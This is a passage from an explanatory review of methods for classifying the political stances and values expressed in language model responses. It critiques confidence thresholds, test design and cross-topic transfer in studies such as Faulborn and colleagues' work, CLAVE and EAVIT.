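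The saving is also smaller than the price per label suggests. Each of Pangakis and Wolken's tasks used GPT-4 to label 1,000 training texts but still needed 1,500 human labels: 250 to adjust the instructions, 250 to choose the training settings and 1,000 for the final test. At their price for trained assistants, the human labels cost about $280, and GPT-4's labels bring the total to roughly $295. A project with human labels throughout could skip the 250 for the instructions and would pay about $420, so using GPT-4 saves 30% of the labelling budget.

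## Training a stance classifier, step by step

Faulborn and colleagues labelled 1,584 of their 88,110 responses by hand, less than 2%, and used most of those labels to train a classifier to label the rest. Their study, published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, is a good example of the process. Its headline result, a macro F1 of 0.93, is based on only about two thirds of the test responses.

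### Collecting the responses

The researchers started with 89 political statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey, an international survey of public attitudes designed and validated by social scientists. Each statement leans left or right and concerns either economic or cultural issues. The researchers used the original of each statement, a paraphrase, and a version that GPT-4 rewrote to reflect the opposite political side.

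They then put each form to the models in ten framings. One was the bare statement. Others asked the model to respond, asked for its opinion, asked whether the statement was true, or added an emotional appeal. One, named "likert" after the rating scale, asked for a number from 1 to 5. Three forms and ten framings make 30 prompt versions of each statement. They ran each prompt three times on each model because these models pick their words partly at random. In total, 89 statements × 30 versions × 11 models × 3 runs gives 88,110 responses.

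The eleven evaluated models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and nine open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families. Four of the nine were *base models*, trained only to continue a text. The other five were *instruction-tuned*, or trained further to answer requests. Prompting the two OpenAI models cost $54.

### The classifier they tried first

An off-the-shelf classifier would have made hand-labelled training data unnecessary, and one already had a good record. Feng, Park and colleagues placed 14 language models on the Political Compass in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). For models of the BERT type, which fill in missing words, they used the sentence "I [blank] with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". For models that generate text, they asked for a reply to each of the test's 62 propositions and classified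 it using a version of the pretrained language model BART-Large that had been trained on natural language inference.

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding how one text, the premise, relates to another, the hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if a reader of the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true, "contradiction" if they would conclude that it is false, and "neutral" if they would conclude neither. BART learned the task from MultiNLI, a collection of more than 400,000 labelled pairs from sources such as fiction, government reports and telephone conversations.

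Stance detection fits this format if the response serves as the premise and each possible stance becomes a hypothesis. Take the invented response from earlier about pensioners losing their homes, which ends by saying that a rent cap would stop the misery:

| Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|
| The author agrees that rents should be capped. | Entailment |
| The author disagrees that rents should be capped. | Contradiction |
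| The author takes no side on whether rents should be capped. | Contradiction |

The model calculates how strongly the response entails each hypothesis, and the most strongly entailed hypothesis determines the label. BART can do this without any examples of stance, so it is a zero-shot classifier. The pair of response and hypothesis must include the statement, because the statement is the target of the stance.

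Feng and colleagues offered BART only two labels, "agree" and "disagree". The standard software for this kind of classification turns the two entailment scores, *a* and *d*, into probabilities:

P(agree) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵈ)

P(disagree) is 1 minus P(agree), so one of the two is always at least 0.5, even if the response has nothing to do with the statement. Older models did give unrelated responses. When asked about the proposition that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote about women entrepreneurs and the hiring of white men.

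To check the classifier, three graduate students labelled 110 responses. Their agreement was high (Fleiss' kappa of 0.85), and they found a clear stance in 80 of the responses. BART labelled 97% of those 80 correctly. Accuracy on all 110 falls to about 71% if a response without a clear stance counts as an error whenever BART labels it "agree" or "disagree".

Feng and colleagues used the classifier's confidence to deal with the problem. BART's average confidence was 0.90 on the clear responses and 0.76 on the unclear ones, so they collected ten responses per proposition, discarded those with a confidence below 0.9, and averaged the scores of the rest. This should remove most of the unclear responses, but it probably also removes many clear ones, because the cut-off equals the average confidence for clear responses.

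The 14 models fell in all four quadrants of the compass, with the BERT family more authoritarian than the GPT family. Those models are now several generations old, but another experiment in the study still matters for anyone building a classifier. The researchers trained RoBERTa further on left-leaning or right-leaning text, then built hate-speech detectors from the resulting models. The detectors' overall accuracy, averaged over the classes, ranged only from 88.3% to 88.8%, but they differed significantly in how they treated hate speech against particular groups. A stance classifier also starts from a pretrained model, so it could be uneven in the same way without the overall score showing it.

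The same zero-shot method did poorly when Faulborn and colleagues compared its labels with their own. They report that fine-tuning roughly doubled the macro F1 to 0.93 and put about five times as many responses above the confidence threshold. The zero-shot version must therefore have scored a little under 0.5, with only one response in seven above the threshold.

Differences between the two tests help explain the gap between 97% and this result. Feng and colleagues tested two labels on responses with a clear stance, while Faulborn and colleagues needed four: "agree", "disagree", "neutral" and "unrelated". Nearly half of the responses in their published test results belong to the "neutral" and "unrelated" classes. The evaluated models and most of the prompts were different too, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

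### Fine-tuning

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of a new task. To get these examples, Faulborn and colleagues drew four responses at random from each of the 330 combinations of prompt version and model, a stratified sample of 1,320. One author labelled them, which took about 44 hours at two minutes each. For the gold standard, two authors independently labelled another 264 randomly chosen responses, then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.68.

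Training then proceeds in small steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of labelled examples, here four, and calculates the loss for each, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.11 at 0.9. The program then works out how each weight in the network contributes to the loss and adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it.

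Faulborn and colleagues ran 1,750 such steps. If each response supplied one example per pass, they trained the model on each one about five times. They used a very low learning rate, 0.00002, to keep the adjustments small and preserve what the model had already learned about language. Training took less than an hour on a single Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre graphics chip.

Training on the 1,320 examples leaves the network's structure unchanged but moves the boundaries between its labels. MultiNLI contains no chatbot answers, so BART's earlier training would not have included examples of how a chatbot typically declines to take a side, or of a base model continuing a questionnaire by inventing the next question. From the new examples, the classifier can learn to label those refusals as neutral and the invented questions as unrelated. It also learns the labelling author's habits, including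 where that author draws the line between a hedged "agree" and "neutral".

### What the test measured

These are the published results for each class. The last two columns, derived from the precision and recall figures, show how many responses the annotators and the classifier put in each class.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 | Annotators' count | Classifier's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
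| Agree | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 55 | 51 |
| Disagree | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 39 | 44 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 46 | 41 |
| Unrelated | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 42 | 46 |
| Total | | | | 182 | 182 |

The classifier makes 12 errors in 182 predictions, an accuracy of 93%. The macro F1 is also 0.93, and no class is much worse than the others. The classifier predicts "disagree" slightly too often and "agree" slightly too rarely.

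The gold standard had 264 responses, but the table covers only 182. The other 82, or 31%, evidently fell below the confidence threshold. Faulborn and colleagues used the classifier's entailment probability as its confidence and excluded every response below 0.9, which also removed about a third of the full dataset. The macro F1 of 0.93 therefore describes the classifier's performance on the high-confidence responses that went into the final score, not on everything the models wrote.

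The remaining 182 responses were much easier to classify than the full set of 264. On the 182, the classifier's agreement with the final human labels works out to a kappa of 0.91, while the two authors' agreement with each other on all 264 was only 0.68. With four classes of similar size, a kappa of 0.68 means that they disagreed on about a quarter of the responses. Many of these disputed responses were probably among the other 82, though the paper doesn't report the overlap.

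However, the classifier can have low confidence in a clear response. The prompt that asked for a number from 1 to 5 often got a single digit, which the classifier regularly scored at a confidence of around 0.8, so the threshold would have excluded it. The researchers therefore wrote a special rule for that prompt, counting 1 and 2 as "disagree", 3 as "neutral", and 4 and 5 as "agree". The classifier handled the remaining answers to that prompt, and all answers to the other nine, with the usual threshold. If nobody had checked what the threshold removed, one of the ten prompts could have lost most of its data unnecessarily.

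### From labels to a left–right score

The score rests on the difference between agreement and disagreement, calculated separately for left-leaning and right-leaning statements:

L = (agree − disagree) ÷ (agree + disagree + neutral), for left-leaning statements

R = the same, for right-leaning statements

bias = (R − L) ÷ 2

Unrelated responses don't count. The score runs from −1, for a model that agrees with every left-leaning statement and rejects every right-leaning one, to +1 for the reverse. Applying the formula separately to economic and cultural statements gives a score for each dimension.

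Suppose a model gives 100 usable responses to each kind of statement:

| Statements | Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Agree minus disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Right-leaning | 30 | 50 | 20 | −0.2 |

The bias is (−0.2 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = −0.3, so the model leans left.

Using statements from both sides protects the score against acquiescence. A model that agreed with everything would have L = 1 and R = 1, so its bias would be 0. The classifier's slight preference for "disagree" also largely cancels out, as long as it is equally strong for both kinds of statement.

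The disadvantage is that a bias of 0 can mean several things. A model scores 0 if it gives a balanced answer to every statement or if it agrees with both sides, and a model that answers at random also scores 0 on average. Reporting L, R and the share of neutral answers takes no extra work and makes these cases much easier to distinguish than reporting the bias alone.

### What happens to the discarded third

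Discarding responses will probably distort an opinion score, because the discarded responses are unlikely to have scored the same as those that remain. Hedged responses are harder to classify than blunt ones, and a model may hedge more on one side of politics than on the other.

Suppose the model in the example rejects right-leaning statements bluntly, but hedges half of the time when it agrees with one ("There is some merit in this, although..."). If the classifier drops only those 15 hedged responses out of 200, R changes from −0.2 to −0.41 and the bias from −0.3 to −0.41, so the model looks a third more left-leaning than it is. If the threshold instead removes all 40 neutral responses, the bias becomes −0.38. Dropping half of the model's agreement with left-leaning statements would instead shrink the bias to −0.17.

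If the threshold removes a third of the responses on each side and the rest give a bias of −0.3, the bias over all responses is two thirds of −0.3 plus one third of the bias among the discarded ones. That comes to −0.2 if the discarded responses were balanced on average, but it could be as low as −0.53 or as high as +0.13 if they all pointed the same way politically. These extremes are unlikely, but the responses that pass the threshold can't rule them out. The study's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because Faulborn and colleagues calculated them from 10,000 random resamples of the labelled responses, which measures only the effect of chance on the responses they kept.

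The base models also lost more of their responses than the other models did. A large share either fell below the threshold or counted as unrelated, which makes their confidence intervals much wider. This affects one of the study's main comparisons, between base models and their instruction-tuned versions. The base-model responses that remain are the ones that happen to look like clear answers, and they may differ politically from the rest.

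Faulborn and colleagues could check this with data they already have. They have human labels for all 264 test responses, including the 82 that the classifier wasn't sure about, so they could compare those 82 with the rest. The comparison would be rough with so few responses, but it would reveal a strong tilt. They also plotted the F1 score and the number of remaining responses at different thresholds, and plotting the bias score the same way would show whether a model's position depends on the cut-off. Labelling a few hundred discarded responses by hand would give a clearer answer than either check.

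Another option is to treat a missing opinion as a separate result. Wachter and colleagues (2025) modelled whether a language model avoids a question separately from which way its open-ended answers lean. They found that off-the-shelf models frequently avoided political prompts, and argue that this casts doubt on earlier claims of partisan bias. Faulborn and colleagues' "neutral" class counts some avoidance in the score, pulling it towards zero, but evasive answers that are hard to classify are left out altogether. A table of each model's share of neutral, unrelated and discarded responses would let readers see the difference.

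### What the study found about the models

None of the eleven models was clearly on the right. Instruction-tuned models were further left than their base models in all three open families, and larger models scored much like smaller ones. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly left by this group's standards, while GPT-4 was close to the centre. Even the most left-leaning models were well short of the extreme, hence the "only a little" in the paper's title.

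The base models scored around zero, but this is weak evidence that they are impartial, because their scores had wide margins of error and depended heavily on the prompt. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored moderately left when asked for its opinion, and far to the right when prompted with "please respond", wording very similar to the main prompt of Feng and colleagues. The instruction-tuned models were steadier, apart from GPT-3.5, and no wording moved them to the other side of the spectrum.

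The choice of questionnaire also affected the results. The Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look more left-leaning than the World Values Survey did, and exaggerated the cultural lean of three other models. The two questionnaires ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.71 on economic issues and 0.6 on cultural ones. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse work should not expect society's support, which counts as right-wing, and with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing.

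A gap of 0.1 between two models' scores could come from the wording of the statements alone, so small differences deserve little weight. As a check, the researchers had Llama 3.1 instead of GPT-4 rewrite the statements and recalculated the scores of nine models, separately for the paraphrases and the reversed statements. The score changed by less than 0.1 in 16 of the 18 comparisons, but it changed by about 0.15 on the paraphrases for the two versions of Falcon 7B.

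All eleven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so these scores are out of date. Later work mostly finds a similar lean. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which most leading models lean mildly to strongly left on polarised topics, though it calls the methods of many such studies poor. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared newer models with the votes of real parties, including those in the Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It found the models left-leaning or centrist, and negative towards right-wing conservative parties. This later work makes the general direction of Faulborn and colleagues' result more credible, but it is little evidence of their classifier's accuracy, because parliamentary votes are a different kind of measurement.

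### A test from the same pool as the training data

The training data excluded the 264 test responses but included very similar ones, because both sets came from the same 89 statements, 30 prompt versions and eleven models. On average, the training data contained about 15 responses to each statement. Every prompt ran three times, so some test responses may have been nearly identical to a training response from another run of the same prompt on the same model.

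The classifier can do well on this test by learning a shortcut. If nearly all models reject a proposition that praises one-party states, the classifier can learn to answer "disagree" whenever a text mentions one-party states, without working out what the text argues. It would then fail on a model that defended the proposition. The reversed versions of the statements make the shortcut harder to learn, because the same topic then appears with both answers, but they don't rule it out.

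The test set is also too small to compare the classifier's accuracy across models. It contains an average of 24 responses per model, of which about 17 remain after the threshold. With 17 responses, an accuracy of 93% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so the classifier could be noticeably less accurate on Falcon than on GPT-4 and the test would probably not detect it. Base models lost the most responses, so the classifier was tested on even fewer of theirs.

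Much of this is acceptable for the study's own purpose, since the classifier only had to label the remaining responses from the same pool, and a random sample of that pool is the proper test for that. It becomes a problem when someone uses the published code and data to apply the classifier to a new issue or a newer model. A fairer test for such uses would keep every response to, say, ten of the statements, or every response from one model, out of the training data and measure the classifier on those responses alone. This test would need no new annotation and would take another hour or so of training for each group left out.

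## Classifiers that read values instead of stances

A stance classifier, such as the one from Faulborn and colleagues, gives each response one label for one target. A classifier for value content has to make more decisions, because one response can support several values and oppose others. Responses also rarely mention these values by name. For example, a complaint that tenants need permission to paint a wall appeals to independence without using the word.

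Researchers must also choose a list of values, and the lists differ by theory. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values: self-direction (choosing one's own thoughts and actions), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control), security (safety and stability), tradition (respect for custom and religion), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking norms), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature). Moral foundations theory covers only morality. Its five categories, each paired with an opposite, are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). The response about pensioners losing their homes would probably count as security on Schwartz's list and as care under moral foundations theory,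 which has no category for security, pleasure or ambition.

The words that signal a value also depend on the subject. Liscio, Dondera and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values*, give the example of safety, which means wearing seat belts when the subject is driving and wearing face masks when it is COVID-19.

### Value FULCRA

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2023) built one of the first datasets that links language model responses to Schwartz's ten values. They took 2,500 questions designed to provoke harmful answers, with two responses to each from open models. They labelled the responses using more than 50 narrow items, such as "have privacy" and "be ambitious", which they grouped into the ten values. A response gets +1 for a value it supports, −1 for one it opposes and 0 if there is no clear connection.

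One question is how much hitmen cost. A response warning that hiring one is illegal gets +1 for conformity, security and benevolence. A response listing prices gets −1 for conformity and security but +1 for achievement. Achievement was common throughout the dataset because the researchers counted completing the user's task as a sign of it. A chatbot could therefore score high on achievement by being helpful, whatever view it expressed.

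GPT-4 did most of the labelling. It labelled each response under five prompts, and the researchers took the majority label. Three annotators with master's degrees in psychology then corrected the responses on which the five runs disagreed most. On a sample of 200 responses, GPT-4 was about as consistent across prompts as the annotators were with each other, at roughly 0.72 for the ten values. This shows its labels were stable, but GPT-4 can make the same mistake under all five prompts.

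The researchers fine-tuned five pretrained models on 80% of the data and tested them on 10%. The classifier reads the definition of one value together with the question and the response, and returns −1, 0 or +1. It therefore runs ten times per response. These are the accuracies of three of the five:

| Value | BERT-large | DeBERTa-large | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 94.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
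| Stimulation | 93.8% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Hedonism | 93.8% | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Power | 87.2% | 89.4% | 90.7% |
| Universalism | 84.6% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| Achievement | 73.0% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Conformity | 68.2% | 73.0% | 76.7% |
| Self-direction | 72.1% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| Security | 59.8% | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Benevolence | 61.2% | 68.6% | 63.0% |
| Overall | 78.8% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

Overall accuracy overstates how well the classifiers perform, because hedonism and stimulation rarely appear in these responses. All five models scored between 93.5% and 94.4% on hedonism, as one would expect if they mostly answered "no connection". Security, conformity and benevolence appear often, and the best classifier averaged only 70% on them. Its overall accuracy of 83.2% means that it gets an average of 1.7 of the ten labels wrong per response. The paper reports no F1 scores.

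The researchers also ran the Llama 2 classifier on answers to 500 new questions from the same source, given by GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and Vicuna-13B. They compared the value scores with two automatic safety measures, both of which ranked the GPT models first and Vicuna last. The value scores were consistent with this ranking, as Vicuna and the larger Llama 2 scored lower on security, conformity, benevolence and universalism. But nobody labelled the values in these responses by hand. Safe answers in the dataset usually supported those four values and unsafe ones opposed them, so a classifier that had learned only to tell refusals from harmful instructions could have passed this test.

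### CLAVE

A year later, three of the same researchers retested that classifier on data that people had labelled or relabelled, partly because some of the existing labels were poor. Its accuracy fell to 72.4%, and was 61.7% on reworded versions of the texts. The mix of texts had also changed, so better labels may not explain the whole drop.

Yao, Yi and Xie (2024) argue in *CLAVE* that both usual kinds of classifier have a weakness. Small fine-tuned models learn the wording of their training examples and miss unfamiliar ways of expressing a value. Large prompted models handle new wording, but are biased towards common ideas of what is valuable and apply less familiar theories badly. CLAVE combines the two through *value concepts*, short general descriptions of what a response does.

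For each value, CLAVE gives GPT-4 labelled examples in small batches of similar texts, and GPT-4 lists the features that justify the labels. The program merges features with nearly the same meaning to form a pool of concepts. GPT-4 then describes the features of each new response, and the program matches each feature to the most similar concepts in the pool, or keeps the new description if nothing is similar enough. A small model, fine-tuned on the human labels, uses these concepts and the value's definition to classify the response as supporting the value, opposing it or unrelated to it. In one example, a reply about burning down a house for the insurance and a refusal to explain how to join a terrorist organisation both produce the concept "discouraging illegal activities and advising lawful actions". CLAVE classified both correctly, while a fine-tuned Llama 2 classified only the first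 correctly.

According to the abstract, CLAVE needs fewer than 100 human-labelled samples per value. The main experiments used more, with up to 100 per value for each of the three labels, or 2,463 in total for Schwartz's ten values. In further tests with 10, 20 and 50 examples per label, CLAVE's lead over ordinary fine-tuning was largest with 10 or 20. Using 10 per label would require 300 labelled examples for all ten values.

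The researchers tested CLAVE on texts like the training data, on reworded versions, and on questions from a different dataset. These are the accuracies for Schwartz's values:

| Classifier | Similar texts | Reworded texts | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 53.8% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 76.3% | 70.9% | 76.2% |
| CLAVE with Mistral 7B | 75.3% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
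| CLAVE with Llama 2 7B | 69.9% | 82.1% | 83.7% |
| ChatEval (prompted models that debate) | 16.5% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| Three crowd workers | 60.2% | 68.7% | 88.9% |

ChatEval's results cast doubt on CLAVE's apparently clear gain in accuracy on unfamiliar texts, which seems to come with a small loss on familiar ones. ChatEval did worse than random guessing on the first set but almost matched CLAVE on the other two. Two other prompting methods, which scored 25% and 41% on the first set, got exactly the same 82.35% as ChatEval on the new questions. Most likely, one label dominates the last two sets and these methods nearly always chose it. If so, CLAVE's 82–84% on new questions is hardly better than always choosing that label. Macro F1 would settle this, but the paper reports only accuracy.

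The results for other value systems are also mixed. On a list of safety risks, the fine-tuned Mistral fell from 88.6% on similar texts to 53.5% on new questions, while CLAVE stayed at 88.7%. This is the best evidence that small models miss unfamiliar expressions, although GPT-4 scored 89.6% there with a simple prompt and no training. On moral foundations, CLAVE's accuracy on new texts was about 35%, close to random guessing among three labels.

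The evidence that prompted models favour common values is weaker. GPT-4 scored 85% on safety risks and only 54% on Schwartz's values, but crowd workers' scores also fell, from 86% to 60%. Much of GPT-4's drop may come from the difficulty of the Schwartz task, which has three labels instead of two, rather than from a preference for common values.

### CLAVE in a public ranking

*Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses CLAVE in an online platform that ranks 33 models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The platform scores them on 27 dimensions from four systems: Schwartz's values, moral foundations, a list of values derived from language models, and a safety taxonomy. It scores free-text responses because questionnaires may measure a model's knowledge of values instead of its behavior. In the researchers' comparison, two older models got almost perfect scores on moral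 questionnaires but much lower scores on free text.

The platform keeps generating new questions and chooses them partly for how strongly the models' values differ in the answers. The CLAVE classifier measures those differences. If it misreads one model's style more often than another's on some question, the two models will seem to differ, and the platform will favour that question. Selection can therefore concentrate the classifier's mistakes in the questions that decide the ranking.

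A human-labelled sample of responses from the ranked models would show how serious this is. The researchers instead compared question types, presented a case study and surveyed 15 users. In the case study, o3-mini recommends experiential learning and DeepSeek-R1 prefers standardised teaching, which matches their scores on self-direction and conformity. One matching example is weak evidence of the classifier's accuracy across 33 models.

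### Asking a large model only about the doubtful values

In *EAVIT*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B to list the values in a text and explain each choice, training it on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini. The training data had few examples of some values, so they also had a language model write about 8,000 more texts, many of them aimed at the rare values.

For each new text, the small model answers five times, with some randomness. EAVIT accepts values that appear in all five answers, rejects those that appear in none, and sends the rest to a larger model with their definitions. On a dataset of arguments labelled with 20 Schwartz values, this left about three values per text for the larger model to decide, which cut the prompt from about 2,400 tokens to 450.

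| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, all 20 values in one prompt | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, one value at a time with reasoning | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| EAVIT's small model alone | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| EAVIT with GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The combination clearly performs better than either part alone. RoBERTa's accuracy differs from its F1, and the accuracies in *Value FULCRA* could also differ from the corresponding F1 scores in a similar way.

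When EAVIT's small model makes the same mistake five times, the mistake never reaches the larger model. Such confident mistakes could be more common when the small model is trained on one kind of text and applied to another. EAVIT's main tests used arguments written by people, while CLAVE's Schwartz tests used model responses to harmful questions. Neither covers model responses on contested political issues, which an opinion study would need to score. EAVIT also marks only whether a value is relevant, so an argument for tradition and one against it can get the same label.

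### Moving a moral classifier to another subject

Moral foundations offer more evidence about changes of subject, because researchers have labelled large collections of social media posts with them. Liscio and colleagues used about 35,000 tweets in seven sets, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. They trained BERT on six sets and tested it on the seventh, then repeated this for every set. Besides macro F1 they report micro F1, in which common labels count for more. The averages on the seventh set were:

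| Training tweets | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always "nonmoral") | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| The six other sets | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| The seventh set itself | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| The six others, then the seventh | 0.74 | 0.54 |

On average, much of what BERT learned carried over to new datasets, especially for rare values, because the other datasets helped supply examples of them. But on tweets about the Baltimore protests and on a set of offensive tweets, the transferred classifier had a lower micro F1 than a program that always answered "nonmoral".

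A classifier trained on the six old sets and then on 10% of the new one, around 500 tweets, did about as well as one trained on 90% of the new set alone. But the extra training made the classifier worse on the old sets, where its macro F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.55 after full training on the new one. Training on all seven sets together avoided this loss, so a study that adds a new issue should keep the old examples in the training data.

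Later studies report different results on how well such classifiers transfer to new kinds of text. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) fine-tuned a classifier on several kinds of text and tested it on others. Its AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't, was between 0.81 and 0.86 on arguments and between 0.70 and 0.80 on short moral rules. Random guessing would give 0.5. *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) reported much worse results for classifiers trained on Twitter and tested on Reddit. Recall fell to 0.04 for care and to between 0.01 and 0.02 for authority, so the classifiers missed nearly every text that expressed these values.

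The difference in measures may explain part of the disagreement. AUC measures only the ranking, while recall depends on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". A classifier can rank Reddit comments fairly well and still score almost all of them below a cutoff set on Twitter. In that case, a small labelled sample from the new source would be enough to adjust the cutoff. If the ranking has failed, the classifier needs new training examples.

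### Does a new list of values require new labels?

Researchers can merge value categories without relabeling the data. Because the *Value FULCRA* labels describe narrow items, they can be grouped into Schwartz's ten values or his four broader groups. Splitting a category requires new labels if the old ones don't record the distinction. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) divides fairness into equality and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. The older Twitter labels don't record that difference, so someone would have to reread the tweets to add it.

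Switching to a different theory is the hardest case for a trained classifier. Even CLAVE needs new labelled examples for it, though a prompt might not. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed a prompt on moral foundations, then applied it to Schwartz's values and two other theories by changing the list of values. The prompt covers all the values in one request, which worked much better than a separate request for each. On Reddit comments, using a single request raised the F1 for authority from 0.21 to 0.43.

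The prompted model had no training on Schwartz's values, but it scored higher than a BERT model fine-tuned on American arguments, even on other American arguments. Still, the prompted model's macro F1 was only 0.44. On CLAVE's benchmark, the fine-tuned systems did better on texts like their training data, while the prompted model did better on new questions, with an accuracy of 87%. The doubt about the balance of labels in that set applies here too. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 moral-foundation examples, it often did worse on new kinds of text than it had with the prompt alone.

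A new theory therefore needs a new gold standard even when it needs no new training labels. Chen and colleagues could measure their prompt on four theories only because other researchers had already labelled data for each, and they acknowledge that validating the prompt still takes such data. For a list of ten values, doing without a training set could save anything from CLAVE's 300 labels to the 2,463 in its main experiments.

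### Value scores for current models

The responses in the *Value FULCRA* and CLAVE experiments came from models several generations old, so the reported accuracies are out of date. Some newer studies use a prompted judge to identify values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rates responses on a scale from strongly opposing a value to strongly supporting it, and is instructed to count values that show only in intentions or actions. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) returns to questionnaires, which it runs repeatedly on many models.

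*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) covers ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model answered 1,440 questions that set values against each other. GPT-4o, which is older than all ten, scored each response on how closely it fitted a value and how far it endorsed that value.

The researchers worried that differences in writing style would distort comparisons, so they subtracted each model's own average from its scores. Suppose the judge gives one model 5 for security and 3 for tradition, and another 4 and 2. After the subtraction, both have +1 and −1. This corrects for a judge that scores one model too high by the same amount on every value, but it also removes any real difference in how strongly the two models express values overall. It doesn't help if the judge gets only one value wrong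 in one model's responses, for example by counting habitual safety warnings as a commitment to security.

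## Transfer to new topics

Opinion studies keep adding issues, and the training labels rarely cover the newest ones. Suppose a researcher has trained a stance classifier on responses about abortion and gun control, and now wants to score responses about AI regulation. The classifier will assign every response a label whether or not its training applies. Two invented sentences show what can go wrong:

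- "The government has no business taking this decision away from a woman and her doctor."
- "The government has no business taking this decision away from a company and its engineers."

The first sentence supports legal abortion and the second opposes AI regulation, though they share almost all their words. If a classifier has learned from abortion texts that "the government has no business" signals "for", it will get the second sentence wrong. In texts about gun control, the same phrase usually signals "against", which is also correct for AI regulation. A classifier trained on both topics can't determine the stance from the phrase alone. It has to identify whether the target would restrict the decision described in the sentence.

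A test on a random sample of texts, like the one Faulborn and colleagues used, can't detect poor transfer to new topics. To measure transfer, researchers train the classifier on all topics but one, test it on the topic left out, and repeat this for each topic.

### Eight topics, each held out in turn

Reimers, Schiller and colleagues (2019), in *Classification and Clustering of Arguments with Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran this test on 25,492 sentences from 400 web texts about eight controversial topics. Annotators had labelled each sentence as an argument for the topic, an argument against it, or no argument. The macro F1, averaged over the held-out topics, was 0.61 for the smaller version of BERT, 0.63 for the larger one and 0.42 for an older type of neural network. The researchers called this "very encouraging".

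Reuver, Verberne and colleagues (2021), in *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?*, repeated the experiment with the same data and code. Their average for the smaller BERT was almost identical, at 0.62. They also reported the topics separately, and added a simple classifier that only weighs which words occur in a sentence:

| Held-out topic | BERT, macro F1 | Word-based classifier, macro F1 |
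|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| School uniforms | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Minimum wage | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Nuclear energy | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Marijuana legalisation | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Abortion | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gun control | 0.53 | 0.52 |

On gun control, BERT was hardly better than the word-based classifier. Even these scores overstate how well BERT recognised stances, because "no argument" was easy to recognise on every topic, with an F1 of around 0.80. If that figure holds for abortion, the average F1 for the two classes that express a stance was only about 0.40.

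BERT also labelled more of the sentences that argued for abortion as "against" (44%) than as "for" (33%). If all of an evaluated model's responses argued for abortion, its score, the share for minus the share against, would be −0.11 at those rates instead of 1, and the researcher would report that the responses leaned against abortion. On the minimum wage, BERT labelled 60% of the arguments on each side correctly and did not tend to swap the sides.

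The number of training examples doesn't explain the gap. Holding out abortion removed 591 "against" sentences from the training data, fewer than holding out cloning, nuclear energy or the death penalty, yet "against" had its lowest F1 on abortion. Some topics may be harder to label, even for people. Agreement between experts and crowd workers was lowest on the death penalty, with a kappa of 0.58, and highest on school uniforms, at 0.89. A low score on a held-out topic therefore combines the topic's difficulty with the effect of not training on it.

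Training a classifier on the topic itself helps to show how much of the difficulty comes from transfer. When Reuver and colleagues trained the word-based classifier on abortion alone, it scored 0.60, up from 0.46 when trained on the seven other topics. It also beat BERT's 0.53, although it had only about 2,800 training sentences about abortion and BERT had about 15,500 from the other topics. At least for abortion, much of the difficulty came from transfer.

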